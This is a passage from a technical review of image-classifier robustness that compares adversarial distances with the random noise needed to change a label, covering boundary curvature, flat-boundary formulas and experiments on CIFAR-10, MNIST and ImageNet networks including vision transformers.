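The middle column also holds for every line closer to parallel, so it covers about 68% of random lines. Even at κ · r* = 10⁻³, more than 800,000 times the theorem's limit, noise along most lines must be at least 42 times as long as r*. The upper limit disappears at a much smaller κ · r*, because a typical line misses the far ball once κ · r* exceeds about 3 × 10⁻⁶. Moderate curvature therefore casts more doubt on the exact factor √d than on the general claim that random noise has to be much larger than r*.

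### A condition on the neighbourhood of the image

Franceschi and colleagues replace κ with a condition that allows creases and ignores the boundary far from the image. They take the tangent plane at the nearest boundary point and draw two planes parallel to it, one γ · r* closer to the image and the other γ · r* farther away. The classifier is "locally approximately flat" if, within a distance η of the image, every input on the image's side of the first plane has the same label as the image and every input beyond the second plane has a different one. The boundary may have any shape between the planes.

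Under this condition, the flat-boundary limits on the noise ratio still apply, with the lower limit multiplied by 1 − γ and the upper by 1 + γ. Gaussian noise also requires a small adjustment to the error rate. For Gaussian noise, γ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, the noise ratio lies between 0.28√d and 1.24√d, compared with 0.33√d and 1.10√d for a flat boundary.

The neighbourhood must be large because η has to be at least as long as the noise in the upper limit. For r* = 0.2 and γ = 0.1 on a 224 × 224 colour image, the boundary has to stay within a slab 0.04 thick out to a distance of about 96. A boundary that curves equally in all directions would need a radius of at least about 230,000, roughly 15 times the radius in the sphere calculation at the start of this section.

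The condition is realistic because it need not hold for every input. Franceschi and colleagues note that their results remain valid if it holds only with high probability. The boundary may therefore leave the slab in a few directions, since a random perturbation has almost no component along them. As evidence that deep networks meet the condition, they show that the boundary of CaffeNet, an ImageNet network, bends very little in cross-sections along random directions near several photographs.

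### The limit on noisy images

Curvature could in principle help a classifier as well as harm it. For images that already contain noise, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality sets a limit on that help. In its general form, if a share μ of noisy copies are errors, the share that lie within a distance ε of an error is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ)

for errors of any shape. At σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, at least 9% of the noisy copies lie within 0.1 of an error and at least 95% lie within 0.4. Setting the share to one half gives the bound on the median distance from the previous section, which is 0.23 here. Since a flat boundary reaches that bound, bending it at the same error rate can only bring noisy images closer to an error.

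The inequality puts no such limit on the clean image. Suppose that a CIFAR-10 classifier is correct at every point inside a sphere of radius 5.71 around an image and wrong everywhere outside it. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors 1% of the time, as in the flat case, but the clean image is now 5.71 from the nearest error instead of 0.23. Random noise is almost as effective as the worst-case change, so the noise ratio is about 1. The median distance from the noisy copies to an error, however, falls to about 0.16.

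Ford and colleagues compared five networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with the bound. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and ran a 200-step gradient search from each copy to look for the nearest error. The median distances were close to the maximum the bound allows, as they would be if the boundaries were nearly flat. The search can miss the nearest error, so the true medians may be somewhat lower.

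### Two-dimensional slices

A slice maps the labels that a classifier gives to inputs on one plane through image space. Fawzi and colleagues drew slices for three classifiers. Each plane passed through a random test image and was spanned by the shortest path to the boundary and one random direction. The boundaries were almost straight except at junctions between classes, although one classifier's boundary was visibly more curved than the others.

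Ford and colleagues chose planes through three points: a clean image, an error that they found by adding Gaussian noise, and an error that they found with a gradient attack. In their main examples, both errors belong to one connected region with a nearly straight edge. These slices also allow a numerical test, because the error rate in noise predicts how far away a flat boundary should be:

- On one CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.05 caused errors about 1.7% of the time. A flat boundary would then be 0.106 away, and the attack found an error at 0.12.
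- On another CIFAR-10 image, the network labelled 0.21% of noisy copies "frog" at σ = 0.04. The formula gives 0.115 for this rate. Ford and colleagues state a prediction of 0.081, which would match an error rate of 2.1%. The attack found an error at 0.159, farther away than either figure.
- On an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The prediction was 0.246 and the attack found an error at 0.189.

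For the panda, an attack allowed to choose any wrong label found a much closer error, "indri", at a distance of 0.024. If the boundary at that distance were flat, 38% of the noisy copies would get the wrong label. So either noise at this level often produces the label "indri", or the boundary is far from flat.

In the first of these CIFAR-10 examples, Ford and colleagues also averaged many of the errors they had found with random noise. These errors typically lie about 2.8 from the clean image, but their average lies only 0.33 away because the components parallel to the boundary mostly cancel. The network still misclassifies this average, as it would if the errors filled a half-space, since the average of points in a half-space stays inside it. If the errors lay in small scattered pockets, their average would not necessarily be an error.

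How far away the boundary looks depends on the plane chosen for the slice. In a plane through the clean image and two random errors, the boundary passes close to both errors but doesn't appear to come near the image. The shortest path from the image to the boundary lies mostly outside such a plane, so the boundary can look distant in the slice even when it is close.

Over the longer distances between photographs, the regions are not those of an affine classifier. In *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) took weighted averages of random ImageNet images that a network had given the same label. An affine classifier would always keep that label. The networks kept it for about 80% of mixtures of two images but usually changed it for mixtures of five or more. The regions nevertheless appear to be connected. For 1,000 pairs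 of inputs in each of three settings, the researchers always found a path between the two inputs that kept the label at every point they checked. On average, the path was only 0.01% longer than a straight line.

### Curvature in all directions

A slice shows one sideways direction at a time, but the boundary of a CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,071. The principal curvatures describe them all by giving the boundary's curvature along a set of perpendicular directions, starting with the one in which it bends most.

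A random perturbation of length √d · r* moves the image by about r* along each principal direction. Over that distance, the boundary departs from its tangent plane, to a first approximation, by half of r*² times the sum of the principal curvatures. Positive and negative curvatures cancel in this sum.

Suppose a CIFAR-10 boundary curves the same way in 50 directions, with a radius of 100 r*, and is flat in the rest. The departure is then 0.25 r*, a modest correction. If the boundary curved that much in all 3,071 directions, the departure would be about 15 r* and the flat approximation would be useless. Theorem 2 does not distinguish the two cases, because κ measures only the worst curvature. In both cases, κ exceeds the theorem's limit for m = 1 and δ = 0.05 by a factor of more than 100,000.

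Fawzi and colleagues (2018) measured the principal curvatures of the decision boundary for LeNet and NiN, two small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 1,000 validation images, they found the nearest boundary point and calculated the curvatures there from the second derivatives of the score difference between the two classes. On average, the large majority of the curvatures were close to zero. A small number were clearly positive or negative, more of them negative than positive.

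The strongly curved directions were similar from image to image. Fawzi and colleagues extracted common directions from 100 training images and tested them near 1,000 other images. There too, the boundary curved much more along the common directions than along random ones. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries? (2018)* cautions that principal directions belong to a single boundary point and have no general reason to coincide at different points. These shared directions are therefore averages over many images.

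Adversarial perturbations lie largely in these directions. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), an earlier version of the study, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues projected perturbations onto the 200 most curved shared directions. The projection retained 64% of an adversarial perturbation's length for LeNet and 60% for NiN. It retained only 25% for random noise, which is what chance predicts for 200 directions out of 3,072, so random noise lies mostly outside these directions. LeNet was also much more robust to noise outside them than to noise within them.

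A layered structure doesn't guarantee this flatness. In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) calculated that some principal curvatures of the boundary grow exponentially with the number of layers in networks with random weights. The flatness of boundaries in trained networks is an empirical finding and could differ between architectures and training methods.

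Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measure the boundary's curvature in larger networks in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They note that earlier papers used slightly different curvature formulas without deriving them, and they derive their own from differential geometry. Their main test used a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, with smooth units so that second derivatives exist. For each of 50 test images, they searched for the shortest label-changing perturbation, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on. They then compared the boundary's curvature within the subspace of these adversarial directions with its curvature within random subspaces.

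The boundary curved notably more in the adversarial subspaces. A check on only ten images with a larger network, WideResNet-70-16, gave largely consistent results. For networks with ordinary training, the average curvature near test images tended to be negative, which in Paiton and colleagues' convention means that the boundary bends away from the image. If the same holds on average over random directions, random noise would have to be somewhat longer to cross the boundary than the flat formula predicts.

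Their search also shows that the boundary is far from flat within subspaces of adversarial directions, even though it bends little in random ones. An affine classifier with ten classes has nine boundaries around an image, so an exact search of this kind would find at most nine perpendicular directions, because any further direction would run parallel to every boundary. Paiton and colleagues found 50 for each of 100 images and stopped there. The distance to the boundary also grew slowly from one direction to the next. Perturbations of length 0.25 reduced the ordinary network's accuracy from 95% to 2% along the first direction and to 10% along the tenth.

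Adversarial training, which adds images altered to fool the network to the training data, made the boundary flatter. The effect was weaker in random subspaces, where there was less curvature to remove. All the trained networks in these studies are convolutional, so the results may not hold for vision transformers.

### A network that violates the flat model

Ford and colleagues found one clear exception, an adversarially trained network for MNIST digits. With a flat boundary, a greater distance to the nearest error always means fewer errors in Gaussian noise. This network resisted small worst-case changes better than an ordinary one but was worse in most kinds of random noise:

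| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise on 20% of pixels | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Gaussian noise restricted to the 100 main directions of variation in the data | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Random shifts of pixel positions | 89.5% | 93.2% |

The likely cause is that the network applies a threshold to each pixel. MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, so a network can round dark values down and bright values up without losing much information. Changes below the threshold then have no effect, however the attacker combines them, while larger changes have a sudden effect. If the threshold were 0.5, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 would push about 5% of the black pixels over it, and pepper noise flips whole pixels. The network's response is then no longer proportional to the size of the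 perturbation, so the distance to the nearest error and the error rate in noise don't predict each other.

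## Distances measured around individual images

To test the √d relation directly, a study must measure both the adversarial distance r* and the length of the random noise that changes the label on the same image. Four studies compare these lengths for deep networks, and most of their results agree closely with the flat-boundary formulas. But in one experiment, random noise changed labels far more often than the formulas allow, probably because the attack used to measure r* overestimated it.

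### Why an attack gives only an upper limit

The length of a successful attack is only an upper limit on r*, because the attack may have missed a closer error. To calculate r* exactly, a researcher would have to show that no shorter perturbation causes an error. Ford and colleagues point out that this is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast for large networks.

Researchers can lower the limit by taking more search steps, starting from several points, or running several attacks and keeping the shortest result. An attack can also steer towards one chosen wrong class, but Scionis and colleagues accept any wrong label it reaches, since every wrong label marks a point beyond the boundary. All of this takes computing time, so *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) uses a faster search that gives a less accurate limit.

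The remaining error is hard to estimate. Researchers usually judge an attack by the average or median length of the perturbations it finds, which shows whether it beats another attack. *AttackBench* (2024) notes that these figures don't show how far an attack is from the best possible result.

Tolerance to random noise is easier to measure than r*. One adds noise to the image many times and raises the noise level until the classifier gets a chosen share of the noisy copies wrong. More samples make the result more precise. In studies that work this way, the numerator of the noise ratio is fairly accurate, but the denominator, which comes from an attack, may be too large. The measured ratio therefore tends to be too low, so a weak attack can't explain a large one. For example, if an attack returns 1.5 times the true r*, a true ratio of 300 is measured as 200.

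### Searches within random subspaces

Fawzi and colleagues (2016) tested the √(d/m) relation for semi-random noise on LeNet networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on two ImageNet networks, VGG-F and VGG-19. For each of 1,000 images per network, they drew a random subspace and used a search similar to DeepFool to look for the shortest perturbation in it that changed the label. They divided the length of this perturbation by r*, which they estimated with the same kind of search in the whole space. They then averaged these ratios and divided the average by √(d/m), so a result of 1 means that the average ratio equals the predicted one.

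The smallest subspaces had one hundredth as many dimensions as the image, so the predicted ratio is 10. The table shows the averages and standard deviations that Fawzi and colleagues report. The last column, calculated for comparison, gives the standard deviation that the random choice of subspace alone would cause if there were only one rival class with a flat boundary.

| Network | m = d/4 | m = d/36 | m = d/100 | Flat-boundary spread at m = d/100 |
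|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.05 ± 0.34 | 0.33 |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.10 ± 0.19 | 0.14 |
| VGG-F (ImageNet) | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.04 ± 0.06 | 0.02 |
| VGG-19 (ImageNet) | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.08 | 0.02 |

Every average is within 10% of the prediction. For MNIST, the spread of 0.34 is almost exactly what random subspaces of about eight dimensions would produce. The results for the ImageNet networks vary three or four times as much as the flat calculation predicts, but their standard deviation of 0.08 is still small.

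The ImageNet averages of 1.04 are too high to be sampling error, because an average over 1,000 images has a standard error below 0.003. Additional rival classes would lower the ratio, so they can't be the cause. Either the boundaries bend slightly away from the images, or the search worked slightly less well within subspaces than in the whole space.

Because Fawzi and colleagues had to search for both lengths, errors in the two can cancel. If every perturbation they found were 30% too long, the table would be the same. The experiment therefore supports the √(d/m) relation but does not confirm the values of r*.

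It also does not test purely random noise, which corresponds to m = 1. For VGG-F and VGG-19, the smallest subspaces still had about 1,505 dimensions. At m = 1, the perturbation would typically be about 39 times as long as in those subspaces. The gap between a uniformly curved boundary and its tangent plane grows as the square of that length, so it would be about 1,500 times as large. The averages in the table would also stop being useful, because the average ratio for a single flat boundary is infinite at m = 1. Fawzi and colleagues show purely random noise on only one photograph, the cauliflower.

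### Purely random noise

Ford and colleagues tested random noise on three CIFAR-10 networks and two ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the standard deviation σ at which Gaussian noise produces a 1% error rate. They then used projected gradient descent (PGD) to search for the nearest error. This attack repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the network's loss fastest and shortens the perturbation whenever it exceeds a set limit. If the decision boundary is flat, the nearest error should be 2.33σ away.

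In a plot of median distance against median σ for groups of 50 images, most groups lay close to the flat-boundary line. A weak attack would have put the points above the line, so the agreement suggests that PGD found errors nearly as close as the nearest ones.

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most from the line, with errors farther away than predicted. Its boundary may be curved, but an attack that missed the nearest errors would produce the same deviation, and the plot doesn't show which is the cause. The search also stopped at a length of 1. Images with a σ above 0.43 have a predicted distance greater than 1, so they would fall below the line even if the boundary were flat.

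Group medians can hide large discrepancies on single images. On the panda photograph, the attack targeting "miniature poodle" found an error at roughly the distance predicted for that label, but the unrestricted attack found one about eight times closer. Using the longer distance as r* would make the noise ratio about eight times too small. For a fair comparison, the noise test and the attack should either both count any wrong label or both count only the same wrong class.

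Franceschi and colleagues tested more strictly how the ratio grows with d by applying the constant they had fitted to their affine digit classifier, 0.72, to VGG-19 without refitting it. They repeated the digit experiment on 200 ImageNet images, with the same 1.5% criterion and a range of values of p, and estimated the worst-case change with DeepFool.

For Euclidean length, the formula with this constant predicts a ratio of 0.51√d, which is 14 for a digit image and 198 for a 224 × 224 colour image. The prediction closely matched the VGG-19 measurements for every p tested, although the paper shows this only in a graph, with no numerical measure of the error. If the ratio actually grew as d^0.4, the √d formula with a constant fitted to digits would have given VGG-19 predictions about 70% too high. The match for values of p other than 2 also supports the paper's assumption that the network's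 sensitivity is spread over many pixel values.

The VGG-19 result suggests that the 4% excess in the subspace experiment more likely came from a slightly less successful search within the subspaces than from a uniform bend in the boundary. A uniform bend large enough to cause the excess would have put the boundary about 0.04 r* from its tangent plane at a distance of 10 r*. At 198 r*, the gap would have grown to about 16 r*, and the formula for random noise would have failed badly.

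### Rounding errors and noise on white pixels

Franceschi and colleagues also predicted how coarsely one can store an image before VGG-19 changes its answer. Storing brightness at a limited number of levels, called quantisation, rounds each value up or down. If the levels are Δ apart, the rounding errors behave roughly like uniform noise between −Δ/2 and Δ/2. With the constant 0.72, the largest spacing that the network should tolerate is

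Δ ≈ 0.81√d · r*∞

Here r*∞ is the size of the worst-case perturbation, measured by the largest change to any pixel value. For a 224 × 224 colour image, Δ is about 315 times r*∞. If an attacker can fool the network by changing each value by no more than a tenth of a brightness level, the image should keep its label with levels about 32 apart. That spacing leaves eight levels, which take 3 bits per value to store instead of the 8 in an ordinary file.

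The researchers looked for the smallest number of bits at which each of 8,000 ImageNet images kept its label. The formula approximated this number well, and most images kept their label at about 3 bits despite visible distortion.

This test is fairly lenient. One bit more or less changes the spacing by a factor of two, so a prediction that is correct to within a bit can be wrong by that factor in the size of the noise. The researchers also chose the levels to minimise the rounding error and applied dithering, which scatters the errors to make the picture look better, so the actual errors were not quite the independent uniform noise of the theory.

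In another experiment, Franceschi and colleagues added Gaussian noise only to nearly white pixels, with a variance proportional to each pixel's brightness. They scaled the noise to the same total strength for every image. At an error rate of 15%, the theory predicts a noise ratio between ½√d and 2√d, or 194 to 776 for a 224 × 224 colour image. The prediction assumes that the network is as sensitive to white pixels as to others.

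Franceschi and colleagues measured the ratio for VGG-19 on 30,000 ImageNet images and averaged it over images with the same amount of white. The averages were mostly within or near the predicted range, but they exceeded it for very white images. Franceschi and colleagues suggest that the assumption fails for these images because white pixels often belong to the background.

The flat-boundary formula shows how large the difference in sensitivity must be. Suppose the noise is spread evenly over a share q of the pixel values that accounts for a share s of the squared weights (or, for a deep network, of the squared gradient). The ratio then changes by a factor of √(q/s). For the ratio to exceed 2√d at a 15% error rate, q must be more than about 4.3 times s. If white fills 80% of the picture, it must account for less than a fifth of the squared weights, which is plausible for an object on a blank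 background.

### Two thousand random draws per image

Sutton and colleagues set the noise at fixed multiples of the attack length and counted the images that changed label. They trained a separate small convolutional network for each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and for each of several pairs of German road signs. For ImageNet, they tested two existing networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, on 20,480 images.

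Their attack calculated the gradient once, at the original image, and followed it in a straight line. They tried 256 equally spaced lengths between 0 and 5 and defined the attack length as the smallest one that changed the label. They left out images on which no length worked, about 10% of correctly classified test images in a typical CIFAR-10 task.

For each remaining image, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the attack length. They counted an image as susceptible to noise if at least one draw changed its label, a very sensitive criterion that corresponds to an error rate of about 0.05%.

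Their theorem for flat boundaries limits how often this should happen. For noise of 10 r* on CIFAR-10, the limit is one in ten million per draw, so 2,000 draws should produce at most 0.0002 changes per image on average. Sutton and colleagues don't compare their counts with this limit, so the third column below multiplies the per-draw limit by 2,000 for comparison, assuming that the attack length equals r*.

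| Images | Noise radius ÷ attack length | Expected changes per image, at most | Images with at least one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | practically 0 | 0.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | practically 0 | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.0002 | 41% |
| Road signs | 10 | 0.001 | 36% |
| ImageNet (ResNet50) | 10 | practically 0 | 2.5% |
| ImageNet (VGG19) | 10 | practically 0 | 1.4% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are medians over nine tasks and the road-sign figures are medians over five, all for test images. Across all 45 CIFAR-10 tasks, the share at ten times the attack length ranged from 5% to 59%. In every row of the table, labels changed far more often than they would with a flat boundary at a distance equal to the attack length.

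### Why so many labels changed

A moderate error in r* is enough to explain the gap between 0.0002 and 41%. On CIFAR-10, adding noise ten times as long as the attack moves the image along the shortest path to the boundary by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.18 attack lengths. The largest of 2,000 such movements towards the boundary is typically about 3.4 standard deviations, or 0.61 attack lengths. An image whose true r* is 0.61 attack lengths therefore has an even chance of changing label at least once. If the attack were about 1.6 times as long as the true r* on every image, the share of images that change label would be close to the 41% in the table.

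An error of this size is plausible for an attack that calculates the gradient only once. On GoogLeNet, the one-step method's perturbations were longer than DeepFool's by a much larger factor, though the one-step method was not designed to minimise Euclidean length.

The attack sometimes missed closer errors. Sutton and colleagues also drew noise from a ball whose radius equalled the attack length, so any label change in that test was an error closer than the one the attack found. Labels changed for up to 0.26% of the test images in a CIFAR-10 task and for 1.8% in one road-sign task. The average attack length in that task was only 0.24. They tried lengths 0.02 apart, which may have added a large relative error for images very close to the boundary.

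Two CIFAR-10 photographs allow an estimate of the error on a single image. For a picture of a cat, the attack length was 1.94, and 83 of the 2,000 draws at ten times that length changed the label. For a picture of an aeroplane, the attack length was 0.39, and 4 of the 2,000 draws did. Ford and colleagues' formula for flat boundaries converts these error rates into distances:

| Image | Attack length | Label changes in 2,000 draws | r* implied by a flat boundary | Attack length ÷ implied r* |
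|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.94 | 83 | 0.61 | 3.2 |
| Aeroplane | 0.39 | 4 | 0.20 | 1.9 |

A stronger attack on the same two pictures could check these values. If it found errors at about 0.61 and 0.20, the excess of label changes would be due to the original attack missing those closer errors. If it found nothing closer than 1.94 and 0.39, the boundary would have to be curved.

Curvature could produce the extra changes even if r* were correct. Noise of ten attack lengths moves the image far sideways, where a boundary that curves towards the image is closer than its tangent plane. To produce the share in the table, the boundary would have to curve this way in every direction, with a radius of about 130 attack lengths. Sutton and colleagues report no curvature measurements for these networks, so their counts alone can't rule out this explanation.

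The accuracy of the attack also seems to differ between images. With noise at five times the attack length, an image has an even chance of changing label only if the boundary is at 31% of the attack length. With noise at twice the attack length, the boundary must be at 12%. If the boundaries are roughly flat, the shares in the table suggest that the attack was more than three times as long as necessary for a few per cent of the images, and more than eight times as long as necessary for one or two in a thousand.

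Sutton and colleagues used the same 2,000 random perturbations for every image. This doesn't change the expected share of label changes, but it makes the results for different images depend on one another. If the shortest paths to the boundary point in similar directions for many images of a class, one perturbation that happens to align with them can change all their labels. Such chance alignments may explain part of the wide range between the 45 tasks.

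The test is much less sensitive on ImageNet, where images have 150,528 dimensions, so the low shares there are not evidence that the attack was more accurate. An image has an even chance of changing label only if the boundary is at 9% of the attack length. Even with 999 rival classes whose boundaries are equally close and at right angles to one another, the figure would be 13%. The test would therefore have missed an attack that was five times too long on every image. For the 1.4% to 2.5% of images that did change label, the boundary either is at roughly a tenth of the attack length or curves strongly towards the image.

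For the same reason, the ImageNet experiment doesn't test the factor √d. With a flat boundary and an accurate r*, the noise would have to be about 114 r* long before there was an even chance that at least one of 2,000 draws changed the label. The experiment stopped at ten times the attack length, so it confirms only that noise of that size rarely changes the answer, which is a weaker claim than the √d relation.

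### Newer networks

All four studies used convolutional networks based on designs from 2016 or earlier. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on vision models from 2025 or 2026, so the noise ratio of current vision transformers is unknown.

The closest recent measurements come from Paiton and colleagues, who used 100 CIFAR-10 images. They built subspaces from adversarial perturbations and measured the distance to the decision boundary along random directions within them. The distance increased with the subspace's dimension, but less than proportionally. If the boundary were a single flat surface and a k-dimensional subspace contained the shortest path to it, the distance would grow roughly as √k. The measurements are compatible with that prediction but don't determine the exponent.

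Paiton and colleagues also report the fraction of random directions in which the boundary lay outside the range of valid pixel values. Repeating the noise-ratio test on large images would have the same problem. With r* = 0.2 and a single flat boundary, a random line through a 224 × 224 colour image typically meets the boundary at a distance of 115, a change of about 0.3 per pixel value. This is enough to push many dark and bright values out of range.

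## Accuracy on noisy images across models, image sizes and human viewers

A classifier with a noise ratio in the hundreds can still misclassify visibly noisy images if its adversarial distance r* is small. Under the flat-boundary formula for errors in Gaussian noise, at σ = 0.3 the label changes in 0.04% of draws if r* is 1, in 25% if r* is 0.2 and in 47% if r* is 0.02, although the noise ratio is the same for all three images. An image needs an r* of at least 0.49 to keep the error rate below 5% at this noise level.

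### Strong noise on 1,174 trained models

Kim and colleagues tested 1,174 models from timm, a public library of image networks, on noisy ImageNet photographs. They added the noise only at test time. Its standard deviation was 0.2 to 0.44 of the pixel range, or 51 to 112 brightness levels in an 8-bit file. At the upper end, about a quarter of mid-grey values fall below black or above white and need clipping.

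Many of the models are vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and convert each patch into a list of numbers for the later layers. The four in the table differ mainly in network size. They all take 224 × 224 pixel pictures and use patches 16 pixels wide, and all were first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of photographs.

| Network size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy in noise | Loss in points |
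|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 75.5% | 40.3% | 35.1 |
| Small | 81.4% | 62.4% | 19.0 |
| Base | 84.5% | 71.2% | 13.3 |
| Large | 85.8% | 76.6% | 9.2 |

All four networks have the same input dimension d, so the flat-boundary theory predicts the same noise ratio for all of them, about 388 up to a constant. But their accuracy in noise ranges from 40% to 77%. If the theory is right, the larger networks must have larger adversarial distances, but Kim and colleagues ran no attacks, so nobody has checked this for these models.

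Training also affects accuracy in noise. Five versions of the base network have the same patch size and image size but were trained on different data or with different methods. Their accuracy varies by about six points on clean images, from 79.2% to 85.1%, and by 17 points on noisy images, from 57.1% to 74.5%.

Kim and colleagues judge robustness mainly by the change in a model's rank. A model that is 50th on clean pictures and 20th on noisy ones has gained 30 places. They argue that this measure counts the competitors a model overtakes because its accuracy falls more slowly than theirs. But it also favours models that start near the bottom, since these have many others to overtake and few places to lose. The base network with 32-pixel patches, trained on ImageNet alone, climbed 506 places, from 1,075th to 569th. Its counterpart with 16-pixel patches climbed only 375 places but labelled 62.2%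 of the noisy pictures correctly, against 58.4% for the 32-pixel network. For a user choosing a model for noisy pictures, accuracy on those pictures is the relevant measure.

### Patches, pooling and preprocessing

Kim and colleagues recommend four design choices based on the rank changes and some controlled experiments: a larger kernel (the area that each first-layer unit takes as input), smaller images, average pooling, and transformers trained with ordinary supervision rather than with CLIP. The evidence is stronger for some of these choices than for others.

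The argument for a larger kernel is that averaging reduces noise. If the noise is independent across pixels, averaging k × k pixel values makes its standard deviation k times smaller than in a single pixel. Kim and colleagues proved that the noise energy, the square of the standard deviation, falls at least as fast as 1/k² if the kernel is a low-pass filter, which keeps broad changes in brightness and suppresses fine detail. Doubling the patch size from 16 to 32 pixels should therefore cut the noise energy to a quarter.

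However, transformers with larger patches were less accurate in noise. This was true in all nine comparisons in their main table between transformers that differ only in patch size. For the base network trained on ImageNet-21k, accuracy in noise was 73.5% with 8-pixel patches, 71.2% with 16-pixel patches and 65.3% with 32-pixel patches. The drop in accuracy from clean to noisy images also grew, from 12.3 to 15.4 points.

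The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the noise, not the detail that averaging also removes. Larger patches also leave the later layers with fewer patches to process, 49 instead of 196 for a 224 × 224 image. A transformer need not average at all. The base network represents each 16 × 16 colour patch, which holds 768 values, with 768 numbers, enough to preserve all the detail and noise. Kim and colleagues checked their low-pass assumption on simple box and Gaussian filters, which may differ a good deal from the kernels a transformer learns.

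Their controlled experiments support the recommendation better, at least for convolutional networks. They trained ResNet-50 from scratch on five small collections of photographs (pets, everyday objects, aircraft, birds and cars) and varied only the width of the first kernel or the size of the pictures. Wider kernels and smaller pictures raised accuracy itself, not just rank, in noise with σ between 0.1 and 0.22.

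Pooling layers shrink the grid of numbers inside a network by replacing each small window with a single value. Average pooling takes the mean, which divides the variance of independent noise by the number of values in the window. Max pooling takes the largest value, which the noise has usually increased. In a uniform area with noise of σ = 1, max pooling over a 3 × 3 window overestimates the true value by 1.49 on average. Its mean squared error is 2.56, compared with 0.11 for average pooling.

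Replacing the max pooling near the start of ResNet-50 with average pooling raised test accuracy on noisy images from 27.3% to 43.1% for aircraft, from 42.2% to 51.2% for cars and from 41.8% to 49.3% for pets. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points for everyday objects and by 0.7 points for birds, though the gain for birds was smaller than the variation between training runs. Changing the later pooling layers as well added little, so most of the benefit comes from treating the noise early in the network.

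CLIP trains a network to match pictures with their captions. Kim and colleagues attribute the noise sensitivity of CLIP transformers to a preprocessing step that subtracts one constant from each pixel value and divides the result by another. The divisor is 0.5 for many supervised transformers but 0.26 to 0.28 for CLIP, so the same noise is up to 1.91 times as strong when it enters a CLIP network. The theorem behind this account gives an upper limit on the network's response, and that limit is inversely proportional to the smallest divisor.

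The division magnifies the picture as much as the noise, though, so the ratio between them stays the same, and training could in principle compensate by shrinking the first layer's weights. Kim and colleagues tested the effect by retraining networks on pet photographs with different constants:

| Starting network | Divisor about 0.23 | Divisor about 0.27 | Divisor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI's original) | 58.4% | 70.2% | 77.3% |
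| Supervised on ImageNet-21k | 92.0% | 91.9% | 92.6% |

The preprocessing constants clearly affect the CLIP network's accuracy on noisy images, but they hardly affect the supervised network's, which is still 15 points higher when both use 0.5. Something other than preprocessing must explain that remaining gap. Kim and colleagues also tried transplanting individual blocks of weights from a supervised network into the CLIP one, which helped only in some cases.

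CLIP transformers are not always less accurate than supervised ones in noise. On noisy ImageNet images, four CLIP versions of the base network scored between 67.1% and 71.2%, within the range of the supervised versions. They ranked lower than on clean images because their clean accuracies, all above 85%, had placed them near the top.

### Whether more dimensions help

The √d relation can suggest that larger pictures make a classifier safer against noise. But noise with a fixed σ on every value also gets longer as √d, so the effect of picture size depends on what happens to r*. For flat boundaries, three cases mark out the possibilities:

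| As d grows, r* | Length of random noise needed | Random noise needed per pixel value | Worst-case change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| shrinks as 1/√d | constant | shrinks as 1/√d | shrinks as 1/d |
| stays constant | grows as √d | constant | shrinks as 1/√d |
| grows as √d | grows as d | grows as √d | constant |

The tolerated length grows with d only if r* shrinks more slowly than 1/√d. For the classifier to tolerate stronger noise on each pixel value, r* must itself increase.

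The middle row gives the theoretical prediction for networks before training from *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018). The paper starts from the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues that many small changes add up in a weighted sum, so an attack's effect grows in proportion to d. That argument treats the typical size of a weight as fixed, but initial weights are usually set smaller for units with more inputs, so that signals keep the same strength from layer to layer. For a single unit connected to all d pixel values, the weights are about 1/√d in size, so an attack that changes every value by ε moves the output by about ε · d · (1/√d), or ε√d.

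The same weights form a vector of Euclidean length √d · (1/√d) = 1 for every d. Random noise with standard deviation σ on each value therefore moves the output by about σ whatever the picture size, and r* doesn't change either. In a deep network, the gradient plays the role of the weight vector. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that its length is independent of d for a wide class of untrained networks, but their theorem doesn't cover networks with residual connections, such as ResNet-50. They also found that average pooling reduces the gradients, which is consistent with its benefit in Kim and colleagues' noise experiments.

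To test whether the pattern survives training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels wide to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained similar networks at each size. Clean accuracy was the same at all sizes. The sum of the absolute gradients, which determines the effect of an attack limited to ε per value, grew in proportion to √d, as it had before training. Strong adversarial training weakened and eventually removed this growth, but also reduced accuracy somewhat.

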